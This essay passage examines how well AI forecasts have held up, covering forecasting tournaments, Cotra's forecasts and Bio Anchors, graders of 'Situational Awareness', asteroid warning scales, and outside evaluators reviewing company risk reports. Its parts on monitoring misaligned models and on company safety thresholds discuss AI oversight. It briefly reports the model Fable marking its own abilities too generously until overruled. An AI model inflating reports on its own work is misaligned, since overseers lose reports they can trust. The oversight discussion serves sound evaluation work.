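The Brier score also barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. If a harm occurs 1% of the time, a forecaster who says 1% will beat one who says 0.01% by only about 0.0001 on average. Yet a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it prevents is worth taking if the probability is 1% but not if it is 0.01%.

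### The 2022 tournament

The largest direct comparison uses forecasts made from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people answer questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

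Four of them concerned what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
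| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Each question alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be the combined ratio only if the results were independent. All four had much the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected, so the combined evidence may be closer in strength to that of a single question.

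Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI because specialists expect a lot of progress in their own field, and AI did progress a lot. The same optimism may also have made them less accurate on other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts were also more optimistic, and further from the truth, about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

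Individual forecasters of both kinds scored worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Always predicting no change will beat most people in ordinary years but miss every disaster.

Earlier contests had similar results. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, with superforecasters furthest off. In the second year, the machine learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

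### 421 forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, covered a group closer to warners than experts or superforecasters are. Of the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

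Epoch AI reviewed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which shares the forecasters' general outlook. There were eleven questions. The forecasters had been somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and the other numerical questions came out like this:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
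| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because two opposite errors partly cancelled. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which did surprisingly well on the test, and their median was about 30% too low. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

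The remaining four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. OpenAI abolished one category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, a 65% chance for model autonomy, and a 30% chance for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

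Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts make such weapons. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI first applied the higher rating as a precaution. The forecasters failed to predict OpenAI's decision, but that summer's laboratory trial suggests they weren't far wrong about the biology.

This group mostly underestimated what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, though critics would expect it to exaggerate. It did exaggerate how much the public would worry about technology. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast results on the tests of AI ability about as accurately as those who expected them later. Many respondents were also overconfident about revenue. About a third gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of those ranges did.

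### A forecaster who marks her own work

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in that survey. She guessed too high on nearly all the tests of AI ability and far too low on revenue. She then published a new set of forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026.

In January, Cotra's median forecast for METR's time horizons was that by the end of the year, the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She put only a 20% chance on a figure above about 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, although METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

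She also named ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August, she marked them with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, and published the results on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Position in August | Harder task (20%) | Position in August |
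|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play a new strategy game like a practised top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a passable story game | Probably done | Make a very good one | Not yet |
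| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | "Beaten in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at an even pace. Counting the two doubtful ones, there were four, which is a third faster than forecast. Without them there were two, and AI was behind her schedule. So the finding that she had been too cautious about these tasks rests on how generously she marked the story game and the mathematics paper. (Her forecast of the time horizon was too low on a less disputable measure.)

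The markers weren't neutral either. Fable is one of the models whose abilities were under review, and at first it marked tasks as done more readily than Sol did. Cotra overruled its mark on the birthday party task.

In January she had also estimated the probability of some extreme outcomes for 2026, including a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research at a leading company and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems. She published these estimates partly because people tend to assume that anyone worried about AI must be predicting imminent doom. If 2026 ends without a loss of control, the 0.5% estimate will rightly do almost no harm to her forecasting record.

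### A date in the 2050s

Cotra's best-known forecast erred much further in the cautious direction. Her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when developers would be able to build transformative AI, which means roughly what others call AGI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and how fast the available computation was growing, counting better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Her median estimate was the early 2050s.

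Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the report forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase, roughly what the report had to cover, takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

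Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her figure for them came mainly from one paper about image recognition. Someone who updated a later version of the model with measured growth rates got a date of 2030. Her report had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now commonly give.

Nobody can fully score the report yet, because AGI doesn't exist. But the report was wrong about the growth of computation, which has been measurable all along.

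### Whether slow forecasts cost as much

Forecasting too late a date doesn't seem to have hurt Cotra much. Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten article, calls her report a landmark and praises her for seeing how much computing power would matter. The hostile critics he remembers said she was building hype or trying to scare people, not that her date was too late.

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI executives' hype. When he checked his forecasts in October 2026, progress had been faster than he had predicted and only a little slower than the executives had predicted. A reader who had taken the executives' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have had fairly accurate forecasts.

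Forecasters who expected AI to progress faster than it did have had a harder time than those who expected slower progress, because their errors give people a reason to ignore the next warning, while errors on the slow side make it sound more urgent. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner ran a headline about Kokotajlo delaying his forecast. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) had an unflattering headline about forecasters who had been too slow, but its news was that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

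Collections of failed forecasts show a similar bias. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open. Its six earliest entries, from 1958 to 1988, all predicted advances in AI too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September had come true. But like the predictions on Jones's list, these were mostly promises, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

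Some warnings have failed as well. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a verdict of "likely false" to a prediction that AI would cause an incident that year with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The AI Futures Project estimated that real progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in its own scenario.

These few cases suggest that a forecast that is too fast hurts its author's reputation more than one that is too slow by the same amount, though nobody seems to have measured the difference. A likely reason is that everyone can see when a predicted date passes without the event, and a forecast of 2053 can't fail that way for decades. Yet forecasts that are too slow may do more damage to the people who rely on them. A government that prepares too early wastes some money, while one that planned around the 2050s could have no safeguards ready if they are needed in 2030.

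### One essay and three graders

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. It predicts AGI by 2027, enormous spending on data centres, a contest with China, and a government takeover of the leading AI companies. Three people graded it in 2026, and they disagree about what he got most wrong.

| Grader | How they did it | Most serious error |
|---|---|---|
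| Harris, March | Claude checked the main claims, and Gemini criticised the results | AI revenue: at best $60 billion a year, against $100 billion predicted for mid-2026 |
| Dubach, May | His own reading, by subject | Optimism that AI systems would mostly learn to do what people meant |
| Edison, June | Eight predictions, with research and drafting by Claude | The claim that open models would fade |

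Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, originally called revenue the essay's clearest miss. Harris softened the wording after a reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially with three months still to go.

In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, the forum user Edison (2026) marked three of Aschenbrenner's eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The only definite verdict was against the prediction that open models would fade, and even that depends on interpretation. Open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones and much cheaper, but Aschenbrenner may have meant only that the very best models would stay closed, and they have. Edison judged the prediction by what a careful reader would have taken it to mean in 2024. This is a good rule, because otherwise an author can always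 claim afterwards to have meant something narrower.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and energy held up, but most of his political ones did not. AI companies did not merge under the government, and export controls became looser. Dubach's most serious criticism is that Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about controlling AI, and so warned too little about it. Edison's eight claims don't include the one Dubach criticises here.

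None of the three could calculate a Brier score for the central prediction, because the essay calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability. Edison promised to mark the prediction wrong if no system has automated a meaningful share of AI research engineering by January 2028, and asked readers to help define "meaningful" before then. Edison also pointed out that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will include too many numbers and too little strategy.

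### Old predictions as evidence against a speaker

Choosing which claims to count matters even more when deciding how far to trust someone. In June 2022, soon after Eliezer Yudkowsky had written as though AI were virtually certain to kill everyone, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time.

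Two of Garfinkel's examples are predictions that gave a date and failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could destroy the planet to arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate, for instance, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with little computing power suddenly producing an AI that transformed the world. Progress since then has needed vast amounts of computing power and data.

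Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" in the heading above them and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. That was honest, but readers still can't tell how much to discount the list, because even someone who got twenty-four of thirty bold predictions right would leave six failures for a critic to collect.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method, arguing that for anyone who breaks new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people have no embarrassing predictions only because they never made large claims. In his view, counting failures rewards people for keeping quiet. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and still take the general direction of Yudkowsky's views seriously, since so many others had moved towards it.

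Garfinkel answered that a person can be an unusually original thinker without giving reliable probabilities. Being early may even be a sign of drawing conclusions before the evidence supports them. Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, explained why the probability matters. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, preventing pandemics is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, because almost nobody will survive to benefit, whereas if the chance is below 50%, it keeps more than half its value.

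Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. A thinker who is often too confident can still be very useful to someone deciding which dangers to investigate, but a record of overconfidence matters when someone needs a probability to apply the cost-loss rule.

Garfinkel later conceded that he should have explained how he chose the examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which were the first that came to mind. He also thought he hadn't properly supported his main claim about deference. But he stood by the nanotechnology example against readers who compared it to a silly school essay. He argued that few twenty-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it, and that the nanotechnology prediction closely resembles Yudkowsky's prediction about AI.

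Yudkowsky's failed forecasts are a good reason to give less weight to his near-certainty. But they have no bearing on whether his arguments are sound, as Garfinkel acknowledged, and they are no evidence against other people who warn about AI. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. Yudkowsky's record also includes successes. He had argued that Bio Anchors put AGI much too late, and by Alexander's account he was right, though partly for the wrong reasons.

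### Forecasts that nobody can score

People can score a forecast of extinction only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance will have a squared error of 0.01, one who gave it 1% will have 0.0001, and one who called it impossible will have a perfect score of 0. The sceptic therefore scores better on this question, whatever the true risk was.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. One obvious proxy is accuracy on short-term questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute tested by comparing its participants' scores on 38 such questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the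 more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

That result doesn't favour either side. It also isn't strong evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant, because the experts and superforecasters differed so little in accuracy that a correlation would have been hard to detect. Skill at predicting test scores may also not carry over to predicting whether people will keep control of machines more capable than themselves, since forecasters can extend a trend in past scores but have no similar trend for control.

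The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

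## Ways to issue a warning so that being early costs less

Astronomers sometimes have to warn about an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, which nobody in recorded history has seen. Unlike people who forecast human extinction from AI, they usually learn within days or weeks whether a warning was right. They have therefore had practice at withdrawing warnings, and they changed how they issue them after an embarrassment in 1998.

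### The asteroid scare of 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. He told the press that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". He gave no probability because his office hadn't calculated one, and *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* calls his wording "largely subjective". Other astronomers worked out from his figures that the chance must be at least 1 in 1,000.

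Five hours later, two researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had properly calculated the probability of an impact. According to Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, it was below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, too small for their computer to represent. The next day a colleague found the asteroid on photographs from 1990. JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) announced that it would pass about 960,000 km away, well beyond the Moon, and the New York Post ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

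A Finnish astronomer later showed that observations from December 1997 were already enough to rule out a collision in 2028. So Marsden's warning was false, and not a small risk that happened to come to nothing. He could have avoided the mistake by waiting a day for a second calculation, and with 30 years to go, nobody would have lost anything by the delay. Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* roughly follows the popular account, in which the old photographs ended the scare and science corrected itself, and quotes an astronomer who thought nobody had done anything wrong. Chapman, an asteroid researcher whom reporters phoned during the scare, disagrees with that account.

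The correction was slow as well. Chapman writes that two colleagues asked Marsden that same evening to publish JPL's result, and that he refused. NASW's *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System* reports that he learned of the result late, from journalists, because he had been giving television interviews all day. On either account, astronomers had no agreed way to issue a correction.

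### Rules and a scale

NASA asked the researchers to confer before they next alarmed the public. Benny Peiser, who ran an online forum about asteroid impacts, objected that it was better for false alarms to be public, and the next episode partly supported him. In early 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that another asteroid had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth some decades later. He sent his paper to colleagues for two weeks of checking and then put it on his website without announcing it. This avoided Marsden's mistake, but Peiser found the paper and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world reported the story.

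At a workshop in Turin that June, Milani put up a slide covered with an opaque sheet. He said it described another asteroid that might hit Earth, and asked the participants to agree on rules for such cases before he showed it. Under the rules they drafted, the asteroid was too small and too unlikely to hit (less than one chance in a million) to need any review, so he uncovered the slide at once. Because they had settled the rules first, nobody could adjust them to suit the case. For more serious predictions, the International Astronomical Union began to offer a confidential review within 72 hours.

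The workshop also adopted the Torino Scale, which Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had devised. It combines the probability of an impact with the energy the impact would release into a whole number from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (a certain collision that threatens civilisation). In 2005, astronomers softened the wording for levels 2 to 4 from meriting "concern" to meriting "attention by astronomers". The official description of these levels also says from the start that new observations will most likely return the object to 0.

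### The 3% asteroid of 2025

In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. A month later NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, which put it at level 3 on the Torino impact hazard scale. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% six days later.

The estimate could rise like this without anyone making a mistake or the asteroid changing course. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's orbit somewhere along a 1.27 million km stretch, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide and lies on that stretch, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the stretch to 423,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When the stretch shrinks again to 127,000 km, there is a 30% chance that Earth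 is still on it, which would raise the estimate to 10%, and a 70% chance that it isn't, which would drop the estimate to zero. Most asteroids that miss will look more dangerous for a while before they look harmless.

The scale worked well in that astronomers had to retract nothing. NASA and the European Space Agency published separate but similar estimates, and a 3% chance of a hit had always meant a 97% chance of a miss. The response also cost little, since it was mostly extra telescope time. Many headlines still called the asteroid a "city killer", and readers who saw only the climb from 1% to 3% could easily have thought the danger was growing. Nobody seems to have measured whether people trusted astronomers less afterwards, so the episode is better evidence about accuracy and cost than about trust.

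### What a scale for AI would need

Two teams of astronomers who start from the same observations will get nearly the same probability, because they agree on the physics. AI researchers have no comparable agreement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about it are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If Anthropic, METR and Gary Marcus each rated the risk of extinction from 0 to 10, their ratings would look like measurements but would reflect their disagreement.

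A scale would also need a separate definition for each kind of harm. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that everyone will die, and that each step needs its own argument. He adds that multiplying guesses for the steps can mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked. If three steps each have a 30% chance, the chance that all three happen is 2.7% if they are independent, but up to 30% if a single cause would bring about all of them.

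A rating for AI would have to state which precautions it assumes, because AI companies and governments may take precautions in response to it, whereas publishing a rating doesn't change an asteroid's course. A scale for hacking ability alone would be more realistic than one for AI risk as a whole. Britain's AISI already runs repeatable tests of hacking ability, and a rating could combine a model's results with how many people can use it. A model that anyone can download would then rate higher than an equally skilled one that its developer has withheld. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the rating.

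### Promises with a trigger

Developers can avoid naming a date by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to apply a certain safeguard if a model passes a certain test. If the dangerous ability arrives ten years later than expected, nobody has to revise a forecast or pay for the safeguard in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on their capability thresholds for biology in 2025, which is the best evidence that the method can work.

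The trigger has to be something people can recognise, which is harder than it sounds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July 2026, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private version said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When a measurement is that uncertain, a company that assesses itself can choose whether to say it has crossed the threshold.

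Companies can also change their thresholds. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and new biological or chemical weapons. These changes may be reasonable, because a threshold written before the relevant tests existed will often need rewriting. But outsiders then have to compare two versions of a policy to find out whether a promise still holds.

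In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, listed this among reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility and had made other expensive choices for safety, such as delaying Mythos.

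Wanting flexibility was a good reason for Anthropic to change its tests, but a weaker reason to drop its pledge to pause if a model failed them. It could have kept the pledge and rewritten the tests as it learned more. Its better argument is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But that was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge, so people who had relied on the pledge had reason to feel misled.

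A conditional commitment can take the place of a predicted date in a warning only if listeners expect the company to keep it. If the company drops the commitment as its models approach the trigger, people will conclude that it exaggerated either the danger or its own resolve, and they may remember this the next time it gives a warning. One remedy would be to let a weaker version take effect only after several months' notice, and never apply it to a model already in training. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety plans. This makes changes hard to hide but doesn't prevent them.

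### Checks from outside

Marsden's colleagues could correct him within hours because they had most of the data. Outsiders seldom have the data to do the same when an AI company describes its own models, so several companies have begun to give outside evaluators access.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what this can achieve. The first covered a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed from the report alone, but its own tests supported Anthropic's conclusion.

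In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a second claim, that misaligned models (models with aims their developers don't want) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

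Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of good safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They could therefore cautiously support a statement about July, but their main reason for supporting it will stop holding as the models improve.

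Both reviews checked a reassurance, but the same kind of access could also support a warning. In 2023 Amodei offered senators a private briefing on the evidence about biological weapons. An evaluator who had studied that evidence could have told the public whether "a substantial risk" was a fair description, without publishing anything useful to an attacker. If the evaluator had said it was fair and the harm never came, people would still know that the warning had been reasonable, much as South Carolinians knew that Bertha had been a real hurricane.

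Evaluators gained more access in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

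The case for working inside a company is that some dangers appear before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face hack in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a financial interest in this argument because it sells such evaluations, but the argument is sound.

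So far, evaluators have had less access than the companies first suggested. In September, Sam Altman promised them employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the actual programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of groups. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Apollo has four months, but by early December it was complaining that OpenAI had limited its work so much that it might not reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

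Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, and describes this as an essential part of the deal. Every evaluator should insist on the same right, because otherwise the public may assume that an evaluator who reports no problems was free to look for them.

Redactions are harder to deal with. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made the work harder to check. His reason for them is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed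 up AI research could itself be dangerous. But readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest that social ties haven't kept it quiet, but they don't show what it would do if a harsh verdict might lead Anthropic to end that access.

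Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. In a small example of this, outsiders found discrepancies in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. This approach will work less well for evidence about how companies train their models, because that is the evidence they have the strongest commercial reasons to hide.

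### A warning written out in full

The practices that have worked elsewhere can fit into one short statement. This one is invented, including its probabilities, but the events it cites are real:

> I think there is a 10% chance that during 2027 a cyberattack in which AI agents do most of the work will cut off electricity, water or hospital care for at least 100,000 people for a day or more. I assume that utilities and hospitals will repair their software no faster than they did in 2026. My main evidence is that two OpenAI models took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, and that British officials have seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The best evidence against my forecast is that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of those attacks. I would raise my estimate to 25% if a model that anyone can download took over the same network. I would lower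 it to 3% if, by July, the best models had failed to break into most of the utilities that tried them on their own systems. I own shares in an AI company, and they may rise if people think its models are powerful. On 31 January 2028 I will publish what happened and how my forecast scored. A panel of three people whom I didn't choose will settle any doubtful case.

The event is specific enough that people could recognise it, and they can use the assumption about repairs to judge the forecast if utilities act on it. Stating the probability should also help, since doing so improved people's decisions in experiments with weather forecasts. If 2027 passes without such an attack, the warner can point out that the forecast gave a 90% chance of no attack.

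A statement like this can still fail. Investigators may never find out how much of an attack AI agents carried out, which is why the statement provides for a panel. The 10% is one person's judgment, not a measurement. The warning is too long for a headline, and reporters would probably shorten it to "AI will shut down hospitals". Davila Montenegro asks editors to keep a warning's qualifiers in the headline and to say early on what kind of evidence supports it. He also wants them to disclose a speaker's interests without treating these as proof of insincerity. Warners can't rely on editors to do this, but they can write the short version themselves, such as "a one in ten chance in 2027".

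### Hedged or confident

Some AI safety advocates think that careful wording of this kind is a mistake. They argue that politicians rarely act urgently on a statement full of uncertainty, because people who want urgent action in politics speak with confidence. They also argue that overconfidence damages a warner's credibility mainly among technical experts, that the people who matter now are voters and legislators, and that anyone who wants the nuances can look them up.

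Warnings that express no uncertainty may get more attention. Climate predictions that mentioned no uncertainty tended to have more search results online, and Coxon's post, which gave no probability, reached a very large audience. But some officials hold failed predictions against the people who made them, as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan did in August 2025.

The usual reply is that overconfidence uses up trust that people will need later. The same arithmetic as before gives the size of the loss. Suppose a warner privately believes that a harm has a 10% chance of happening this year, and a sceptic says 1%. The warner can report 10% or exaggerate.

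| Chance the warner states | Odds in favour of the sceptic after a quiet year | Trust left in the warner, from an even start | Odds in favour of the warner if the harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 48% | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 34% | 50 to 1 |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 9% | 90 to 1 |

Someone who thinks the chance of harm this year is 10% but announces 90% should expect to lose most of their credibility, because the harm probably won't happen. If it does, the exaggeration gains them only a little extra credibility, since people would listen to them anyway.

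This arithmetic assumes there will be time for later warnings. Advocates of confident language can answer that if the danger is only a year or two away, trust is useless unless someone uses it now. That would be a good argument for someone who knew the date, but forecasters' dates for AGI have moved by years in both directions. If someone stakes their reputation on the earliest date and it passes, people may not believe their next warning, or similar warnings from others.

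Warners can avoid much of this conflict by being firm about what people should do and honest about how likely the harm is. A doctor can tell a patient to have a biopsy this week and also say that the lump is probably harmless. Under the cost-loss rule, a 10% chance of a serious harm is ample reason to take a minor precaution, so the warner has no need to exaggerate the probability. The method works least well when the precaution requires people to give up a great deal. Someone who wants every AI company to stop training new models, for example, will find it hard to persuade people while also saying that probably nothing will happen this year, even if that is true.
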